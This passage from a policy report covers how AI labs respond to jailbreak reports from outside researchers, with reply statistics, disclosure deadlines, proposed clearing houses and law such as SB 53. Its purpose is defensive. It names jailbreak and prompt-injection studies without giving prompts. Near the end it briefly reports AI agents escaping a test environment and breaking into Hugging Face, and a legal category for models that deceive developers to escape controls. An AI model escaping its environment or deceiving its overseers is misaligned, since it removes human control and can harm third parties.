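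Other papers leave out the outcome. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) mentions technical reports sent to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, but describes the process as "ongoing" and gives no replies. The Ben-Gurion researchers wrote only that they had contacted "several" providers. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the researcher notified nobody, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known. Unreported jailbreaks like this are missing from any statistics on replies.

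Reports of other kinds of flaw are easier to count.

| Work | Kind of flaw | Vendors told | Replies recorded | Fixes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's VU#667211 | Jailbreaks | 7 | 1 | Unclear |
| *Adversarial Poetry* | Jailbreak | 9 | 1 | None |
| *Automated jailbreak attack* | Jailbreak | 4 | Not given | None |
| *Your Mailbox Is Mine* | Prompt injection | 67 | 22 | None at publication |
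| *Whisper Leak* | Leak of private information | 28 | Total not given | 4 named |

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt injections in AI email assistants, which the researchers reported to the software's makers. All four makers of agent frameworks acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of 63 app makers did, for an overall reply rate of 33%. None of the acknowledged flaws had a fix when the paper came out.

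*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side channel, a flaw that leaks private information indirectly. The researchers told 28 providers of language models about it in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some providers declined to act, and several never answered despite repeated attempts. xAI fixed this flaw two months before Barton-Cooper's email about a jailbreak got only an automated response. One example of each can't establish a pattern, but the difference fits the suspicion that security teams have a working process for ordinary flaws that doesn't cover jailbreaks.

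### How to count reports that got no answer

Anyone who collects more of these records will have to decide how to count reports that have had no reply. Suppose ten researchers each report a jailbreak to the same lab. Four get a human reply, on days 2, 3, 10 and 30. Three hear nothing for 20 days and then stop checking. The other three hear nothing for 90 days.

The lab could say that it replies in 11 days on average, which is true of the four researchers who got a reply (45 ÷ 4 = 11.25) but leaves out the six who didn't. The average would be the same however many more reports the lab ignored.

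The 40% reply rate may be too low, because it treats the three researchers who stopped waiting after 20 days as if they had waited for 90. One of them might have heard back on day 25.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, avoids both mistakes. It counts each report for as long as someone tracked it. For each day that a reply arrives, the analyst works out what share of the researchers still waiting did not get one that day, then multiplies these shares together.

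| Day of reply | Reports still waiting and still followed | Share of these left without a reply | Estimated share of all reports still without a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 30 | 4 | 3/4 | 52.5% |

An estimated 47.5% of reports get a reply by day 30, compared with the 40% (4 of 10) that were observed to get one. Seven reports are still waiting after day 10. Researchers follow four of these to day 30, and one gets a reply. The method assumes that the three they stopped following would have been answered at the same rate, one in four, which adds 0.75 replies to the four observed (4.75 ÷ 10 = 47.5%).

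That assumption could be wrong. A researcher may stop checking because the lab has made clear that it isn't interested, in which case her chance of a reply was already low. The safest estimate is a range, from 40% if none of the three would have heard back by day 30 to 70% if all of them would have.

The method also shows that the 11-day average understates the typical wait. The estimated share of reports without a reply never falls to half, so the typical wait in this example is more than 90 days.

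No method can estimate a reply rate precisely from a very small number of reports. Suppose a researcher writes to a lab five times and gets one answer. The observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so the lab may answer almost nobody or most people. The same calculation gives a range of about 0.4% to 58% for the one reply in seven in CERT/CC's note, and 0.3% to 48% for DexAI's one in nine.

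It would take about 100 reports to estimate a lab's reply rate to within 10 percentage points. The reports would have to be a fair sample of what the lab receives, which a collection of published complaints is not. Ten reports of the same jailbreak wouldn't count as ten separate reports, since the lab might make one decision about all of them.

### What software security publishes

For ordinary software flaws, outsiders can answer many of these questions. The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in finding vulnerabilities, used the dates in 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but the data for that quarter covers only six weeks and 28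 cases.

Google fixes problems in its Chrome browser faster. Its median time to fix a problem reported from outside the company was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 44 days in 2025. In 2026 the median was between 36 and 45 days, and between 16 and 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

These medians count only fixed flaws, so like the 11-day average they can hide reports that never led to a fix. The Zero Day Initiative limits this problem by setting a deadline. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days and rarely allows an extension. If a patch turns out to be faulty, vendors get 30 to 90 days to produce another, depending on how dangerous the flaw is. A faulty patch is similar to a jailbreak that recurs after a fix, but jailbreak reporting has no equivalent deadline.

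The survey's figures also suggest that the fix rate depends heavily on how a report is sent. When people sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5% to 26% were fixed, and according to the survey, rates were already this low before language models began finding bugs. A low fix rate for jailbreak reports would therefore not prove that AI labs were unusually negligent.

Anthropic publishes good statistics of this kind, but about reports it sends. It uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and tracks what happens after it tells the maintainers. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 reported vulnerabilities on 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them (71%) and patched 629 (12%). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these terms and explains that some totals fell in November because many findings turned out to be duplicates.

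In May, Anthropic (2026) had counted 1,451 acknowledgements for 1,596 reports, or 91%. The fall to 71% may mean maintainers were struggling to keep up. It may also partly reflect the change in counting rules or a larger share of recent reports that maintainers hadn't had time to answer. Anyone with the dates of individual replies could use the Kaplan-Meier method to tell these explanations apart.

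Anthropic also publishes a ledger of 7,349 entries, each with a hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the details of a finding. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. The security company VulnCheck used the ledger to check Anthropic's claims and found 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. It also found a mismatch in the number of findings.

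Jailbreak reports would need more secrecy than most of these bugs, but the ledger shows that a company can publish dates and statuses while keeping the contents confidential. Anthropic publishes no such ledger for the jailbreak reports it receives. It has a policy on deadlines for other people's software, but notes that the policy does not generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. OpenAI does not commit to strict publication timelines even for the flaws it finds in other companies' software.

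### Causes with direct evidence

The simplest reason for the missing data is that the programmes that already measure response times, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's security bounties, mostly exclude jailbreaks. The companies tell people to report those elsewhere, so the programmes' response times don't cover them.

There is also no central place that receives and counts reports. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre describes people either emailing a flaw to the developer, "never to be seen again", or posting it on social media. CERT/CC can publish dates for seven vendors because the reports about all seven went through it. When a researcher writes to each lab separately, only she and the labs know the dates.

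A lab that wanted to publish a total would first have to decide what to count. CERT/CC's note could count as one case, two jailbreaks or seven notified vendors, or as 15 if each jailbreak is counted once for every service it affects. 0DIN recorded a jailbreak that works on 18 models as a single entry. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, was still working on a classification that would put each jailbreak in exactly one category. Anthropic's duplicates show that counting is hard even for software bugs, where it is usually easier to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. But Anthropic published its figures anyway and corrected them later.

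Researchers are partly responsible for the missing data. Few publish the dates on which they wrote to each company and heard back, although many keep the emails. Some have good reasons, such as protecting a contact who helped informally. Others may have submitted their paper before the companies answered and never updated it. The team that contacted four companies in January 2026 could provide a useful record by adding one paragraph.

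NDAs such as the one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign probably prevent some people from publishing such a log. Nobody outside the labs knows how many reports this affects. NDAs can't explain why data is lacking on reports sent by email, because those researchers signed nothing, or why the labs don't publish their own totals.

### Suspected causes

Machine-written reports have overwhelmed many teams that handle ordinary bugs. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He estimates that each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours, so a hundred would take five to twenty working weeks.

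Several programmes have closed or cut back as a result. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty. HackerOne stopped taking submissions to a shared bounty for open-source software, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). The software company Nextcloud suspended payments, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Google first demanded better proof and refused AI-generated reports in its open-source programme, as CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports. It later paused the programme because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to a statement quoted by ITPro.

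The same thing may be happening to jailbreak inboxes. A language model can write a convincing report of a jailbreak that doesn't work, and someone has to run the prompt and judge the answers to check it. GitHub expects to respond faster once its own bug queue has less noise, so noise evidently slows replies. But no lab appears to have said how many false jailbreak reports it gets. Most of these closures also came after the Ben-Gurion researchers and Barton-Cooper had reports go unanswered in 2025. A flood of reports would explain slow replies better than it would explain the missing statistics, since even an overworked team can count the reports it receives.

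Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that labs may stay silent for fear of being sued. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a jailbroken model helped someone carry out an attack, the victims' lawyers would want to know whether the developer had received a warning and what it had done.

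Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that labs worry about liability. OpenAI testified in support of the bill in April 2026 and later withdrew its support, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. OpenAI's initial support shows that at least one lab wanted less liability in general, but not that any lab has ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons.

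Ignoring a report might not protect the lab much. The researcher still has her email, and an automated response helps prove that it arrived. A court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning about chemical weapons than of one that answered and tried to fix the problem. The fear of creating a record is a more convincing reason for not publishing totals than for not replying, because a table of unfixed jailbreaks with dates would help anyone suing the lab.

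Reputation probably matters too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to boast about models that withstand outside testing and lose by admitting that someone has broken one. The first lab to publish its reply rate would also face criticism for every unanswered report, while its competitors could stay silent. Nobody has direct evidence that this motive has stopped a lab from publishing, but it fits what companies choose to announce. A large payout looks generous however the company handled its other reports, while a low reply rate is hard to present as good news. Google said it paid researchers $17 million in 2025, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and Meta said how many reports it had received, a number in the thousands, and how many it had paid for.

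## Would a shared clearing house or a legal duty work better?

A clearing house is an independent body that takes one report and passes it to every affected developer. It would save a researcher from contacting each lab herself and would have a record of when each lab received the report and when it answered. It could not make a lab answer. A legal duty could, but no law in the United States or the European Union appears to impose one yet. The two would probably work best together, but a clearing house would be easier to start with because parts of one already exist.

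### A standard form and a centre to route it

Thirty-four authors from machine learning, law, security and policy proposed a system in 2025 for reporting any AI flaw, from jailbreaks to bad mental health advice. Longpre and Appel, the two lead authors, describe a standard report form, reporting programmes at each developer that legally protect the people who use them, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone it affects.

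The form collects the information a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. Someone with a cross-model jailbreak might fill it in like this.

| The form asks for | What the finder might enter |
|---|---|
| The system | Five models, the version of each, and whether she used the app or the programming interface |
| Timestamps | When she found the jailbreak and when she last saw it work |
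| A description of the flaw | One template gets detailed answers about weapons and malware |
| How to reproduce it | The prompt and the settings |
| The policies it violates | Each developer's ban on helping with weapons |
| Tags that help set priorities | Could help someone cause mass harm; affects several developers |
| How often the bad output appears | 43 of 50 requests on one model, 31 of 50 on another |

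Longpre and Appel want developers to let outsiders report anonymously and stay in touch while staff reproduce and fix the flaw. They point out that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't support this. They also want bounties to cover safety flaws as well as security flaws, which would bring many more jailbreaks into scope.

The Center would contact the model's developer and others, including companies that host models or build apps on them, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. It would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. Stanford HAI calls it "a sort of public clearinghouse of known flaws" and of what developers have done about them. The public entry for a weapons jailbreak would have to leave out the prompt.

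### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's two stages

Barton-Cooper and Gleave deal only with jailbreaks, and first propose four steps each lab could take now: narrow its NDAs, publish its grading rubric, keep reporting programmes open all year for both CBRN and cyber jailbreaks, and regularly share jailbreak data and defences with other labs. Labs have started on some of this. OpenAI's biology bounty now runs all year, and Anthropic has published a draft severity scale, though only for cyber.

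Ideally, a researcher could appeal a lab's grade by asking an independent expert to apply the same rubric. The lab could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and published statistics would include the case. A lab could still insist that a serious jailbreak was minor, but outsiders would see how often it did so.

In the medium term, an independent body would take over most of this work. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade each jailbreak with help from outside specialists. It would then tell all the affected labs and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and pay her a bounty funded by the labs.

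The body would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each model took to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not include reply times in this list, but the body would have the dates to calculate them and should publish them too.

The two proposals conflict over anonymity. Longpre and Appel want anonymous reporting, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want identity checks on everyone who submits. Such checks would discourage junk reports but could also exclude pseudonymous finders such as Pliny the Liberator. The clearing house could accept anonymous reports and ask for identification only before paying someone or showing them other people's findings.

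### Proposals for a government role

Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would give the US government the central role. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it while Claude Fable 5 was offline. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing process for jailbreaks, in which they would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it and test it on other companies' models.

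The agencies would then grade the jailbreak on how wide a range of requests it unlocks, whether it survives long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain it. The government's response would depend on the grade and could range from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model.

Such a process might have spared Anthropic and the government some of their dispute in June, but it would help outside researchers less. Hayum wants the agencies to share information across the US government and authorise public disclosure, but he does not mention replying to the finder or warning other labs. Researchers abroad may also hesitate to send a working jailbreak to an intelligence agency that might use it.

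Two other official bodies, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute, have supported the labs' own programmes. They said the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the way vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list SecureBio among the organisations with overlapping proposals, but the overlap is small. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for independent testing of models' biological abilities, standard tests, and limits on who can use the most dangerous capabilities. These measures would mostly apply before release, whereas a clearing house handles what outsiders find later.

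### What already exists

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website, launched as a demo on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Only 3 of the 12 let people report anonymously. Coordinators and developers told the team it was critical to know whether a reporter had gone public or was about to, yet only two of the forms included that question. Someone who wants to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in their forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

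FLARE-AI replaces these with one form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases that should receive it. At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the rest, reporters got a list of recipients and had to send the file themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't mean their safety teams accept its reports.

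FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default. This protects the prompts, but it also means FLARE-AI can't publish how many reports people file or how many get a reply. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the system leads to more reports or faster handling.

The other mechanism already in use is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which members including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of what the agreement covers.

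About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories" and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. It gave no figures, and outsiders still don't know how many jailbreaks the companies shared, how quickly they shared them, or whether any came from an independent researcher. The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers that weren't members.

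FLARE-AI can take a report from anyone, but few labs receive reports through it. The Forum connects several large labs, but its agreement covers exchanges among the companies that signed it. If the Forum agreed to receive reports from FLARE-AI or CERT/CC, an outsider could reach all its members at once. Someone would still have to contact developers outside the Forum.

| | Who runs it | Who grades the jailbreak | Who hears about it | What the public learns |
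|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center (proposed by Longpre and Appel) | A new central body | Not specified | Everyone affected, including hosts and app makers | The flaw, after a delay |
| Independent body (proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | A third party | The body, with outside specialists | All affected labs and relevant governments | Statistics and the finder's own account |
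| Government process (proposed by CNAS) | CAISI and the NSA | The agencies | US government; other labs not mentioned | Whatever the agencies authorise |
| FLARE-AI (demo) | The researchers who built it | Nobody | Recipients the reporter chooses, if they accept reports | Nothing directly |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (in use) | An industry body | Not specified | Companies that signed | That sharing has taken place |

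### Sending one report through the existing system

Suppose the researcher whose prompt works on five labs' models, one of them open-weight, reports it through FLARE-AI and CERT/CC. Her report could stall at any of these stages.

1. She fills in the form. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs her to the authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise she continues, but if she completes only the six required fields, the labs may have to come back to her for details.
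2. She chooses recipients. FLARE-AI suggests developers based on the models she names, so a lab whose model she never tested may not be on the list. She also has to contact any lab that doesn't yet accept FLARE-AI's reports.
3. CERT/CC receives the report through its VINCE platform. Its staff and an AI security team at the same institute review it and arrange disclosure "if warranted", as Carnegie Mellon University puts it. The university does not explain what makes a jailbreak warrant this or how long the review takes.
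4. CERT/CC notifies the five labs. They can ignore it, as they could have ignored her. When CERT/CC told seven vendors about two jailbreaks in 2025, it listed a statement from only one.
5. Each lab grades the jailbreak. If one calls it minor, nobody in this system can overrule that lab.
6. Some labs block the prompt and others don't. Someone has to test all five models again, including with new variations, and nobody clearly has that job.
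7. CERT/CC publishes a note. It has to decide how much to reveal while at least one model is still vulnerable.

Even if the report stalls at the fourth stage, CERT/CC can publish the date it told each lab and whether the lab responded. Unlike writing to each lab herself, this would give her a public record of any silence that doesn't depend on her word.

### What the law requires of a lab

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, goes furthest of the US laws already in force, but it does not require a lab to answer a jailbreak report, fix the problem or publish a count of reports. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a way for people to contact it, though a general contact form would apparently be enough.

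Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would almost never qualify, because most of the definition concerns actual deaths, injuries or damage. For help with a chemical or biological weapon, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls.

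Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. It must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review the public's. From 1 January 2027, it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Nobody can get the underlying reports through a public-records request (CalMatters, 2025). The summary won't include researchers' unanswered emails, because they don't count as incidents.

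New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Arnold and Llerena doubt that the definition covers the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report of a jailbreak is even less likely to qualify.

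The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect a year later and adds annual independent safety audits for the largest developers, as *Policy Pulse* reports. An auditor could usefully ask to see a lab's log of jailbreak reports from outsiders, if the lab keeps one.

The EU's AI Act also focuses on incidents. Its duty to report serious incidents in high-risk systems, which Longpre and colleagues cite, has been delayed. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separate rules, which have applied since August 2025, require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but again only after harm has occurred.

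The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to what researchers want. Its July 2025 version suggests reporting channels and bug bounties as ways to monitor a model after release. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow their disclosure procedure, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak by chance and emails it in. The code also allows a longer delay when publishing would materially increase the risk, which a lab could argue for almost any weapons jailbreak.

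### What a duty to answer could look like

SB 53 already requires large developers to reply to some of their own staff. If an employee who works on these risks reports a serious danger through the internal channel, the developer must send monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. California could extend this to outside researchers, perhaps once a coordinator such as CERT/CC had confirmed that the jailbreak worked. Labs would then have to send updates on a fairly small number of verified reports and could still ignore junk.

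A lab could also bind itself under existing law. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic promised in its framework that a person would assess every jailbreak report within, say, ten days, missing that deadline could presumably lead to a fine. Only the state's attorney general could bring the case, so the researcher who sent the report couldn't enforce the promise.

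A legal duty to fix jailbreaks would be harder to write than a duty to reply to reports, because lawmakers would have to define "fixed". A strict deadline could also encourage hasty fixes. Requiring a dated reply would be more practical. The lab would have to say whether it reproduced the jailbreak, how serious it considers the problem and what it plans to do.

Counting reports should be easier still. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report evidence of safety failures before anyone is hurt, and that laws could let them combine and anonymise these reports. A lab could then say how many jailbreaks outsiders had reported each quarter, how many of those reports it had answered and how many of the jailbreaks still worked, without describing any of them.

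The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for makers of conventional software to report vulnerabilities and incidents to the authorities. According to *Policy Pulse*, these duties were due to start on 11 September 2026, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. They don't cover replies to the person who found the flaw, but they suggest that fixed deadlines are workable.

### Is it safe to collect jailbreaks in one place?

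An attacker who broke into a clearing house could steal many working jailbreaks at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and it is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally. But CERT/CC and each lab will still have copies of the prompts, and the Forum's members already exchange whole collections.

Storing one more copy of a single jailbreak adds little to the risk that it leaks. If five labs each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. Adding a clearing house with the same security raises that to about 5.9%. The more serious problem is that a breach of the clearing house would expose every lab's unfixed jailbreaks together.

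The body could reduce this danger by keeping only dates, grades and a digital fingerprint of each prompt, and sending the prompt itself to the labs in encrypted form. But then it couldn't rerun the prompt to check a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training classifiers, which would make it a more attractive target. A reasonable compromise would be for the body to keep full prompts offline, give very few people access, and leave long-term storage for regression tests to the labs.

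### Who sorts and grades the reports?

If a shared tool sends a false report to many labs, each of them may have to check it. The low end of Christopher Robinson's estimate for checking a software report is two hours. If jailbreak reports take as long, 100 false ones sent to each of 12 organisations would take 2,400 hours of staff time. If a coordinator checked them first and forwarded none, they would take 200 hours.

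The coordinator could therefore make the labs' triage problem worse if it only routed reports. It needs its own staff to reproduce jailbreaks, and money to pay them. Its bounty would attract more reports, so it might have to require that reports include success rates before it reviewed them.

Grades could also go out of date as models improve, and the most developed scales cover only cyber risks. Neither problem is a reason to delay warning the labs. The body could notify them as soon as it had reproduced a jailbreak, then grade it and date the grade so that someone could revise it later.

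A clearing house for biological jailbreaks could borrow from the SBRC. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes this consortium, which was founded in 2024 and coordinates responses to weaknesses in tools that screen for dangerous genetic sequences. Those weaknesses often affect several tools at once, much as a cross-model jailbreak affects several labs. The consortium also maintains a common definition of which sequences are dangerous, and graders of biological jailbreaks need something comparable.

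### What about open-weight models?

Nobody can patch the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so an embargo that lasted until every model was safe would never end. But secrecy protects these models less, since anyone who can remove the safeguards has little need for a jailbreak prompt.

The clearing house could therefore base the length of the embargo on how much time the labs with hosted models need. It should still tell the open-weight developer, who can strengthen the next version, and the companies that run the model for customers, who can add their own filters. These measures wouldn't stop someone who runs their own copy of the model from using the jailbreak.

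### Would the labs take part?

A clearing house can send a lab a report and publish the date without the lab's permission, but it needs the lab's cooperation to confirm a fix, agree on a grade and fund a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each lab to signal that it will join a shared severity framework if its competitors do the same, so that no company has to go first. They also want the labs to pay for the bounty, which would give the labs some influence over the body that grades them. If governments or foundations covered the clearing house's basic running costs, it could more easily publish an unflattering grade.

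A body that only collected reports and held meetings would achieve little. In June 2026 a US executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house for software vulnerabilities that AI tools help to find. *Policy Pulse* reports a warning from Ilona Cohen of HackerOne that it could become something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee". For jailbreaks, a clearing house's most important power would probably be to end an embargo and publish a high-level account over a lab's objection.

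Antitrust law may worry companies that are asked to cooperate with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's experience suggests they can manage this, since it says its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance and its members have already exchanged jailbreaks. Its brief on information sharing still asked for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). An independent body that relayed outsiders' reports would require even less direct contact between labs than the Forum does. A shared bounty might need more care, because competitors would be agreeing on what to pay researchers.

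Liability is a harder obstacle, because a lab that worries about creating evidence for a lawsuit won't welcome an independent body that records every report. Once the body exists, though, the lab would gain even less from ignoring a report than it does now.

Lawmakers could also give labs a reason to respond. SecureBio proposes liability protection for developers that submit their models to independent biological tests and address the risks those tests reveal. Lawmakers could offer similar protection to labs that answer jailbreak reports promptly and make a reasonable effort to fix the problem. A lab that leaves a report unread should get no protection, since the law would be meant to discourage that behaviour.
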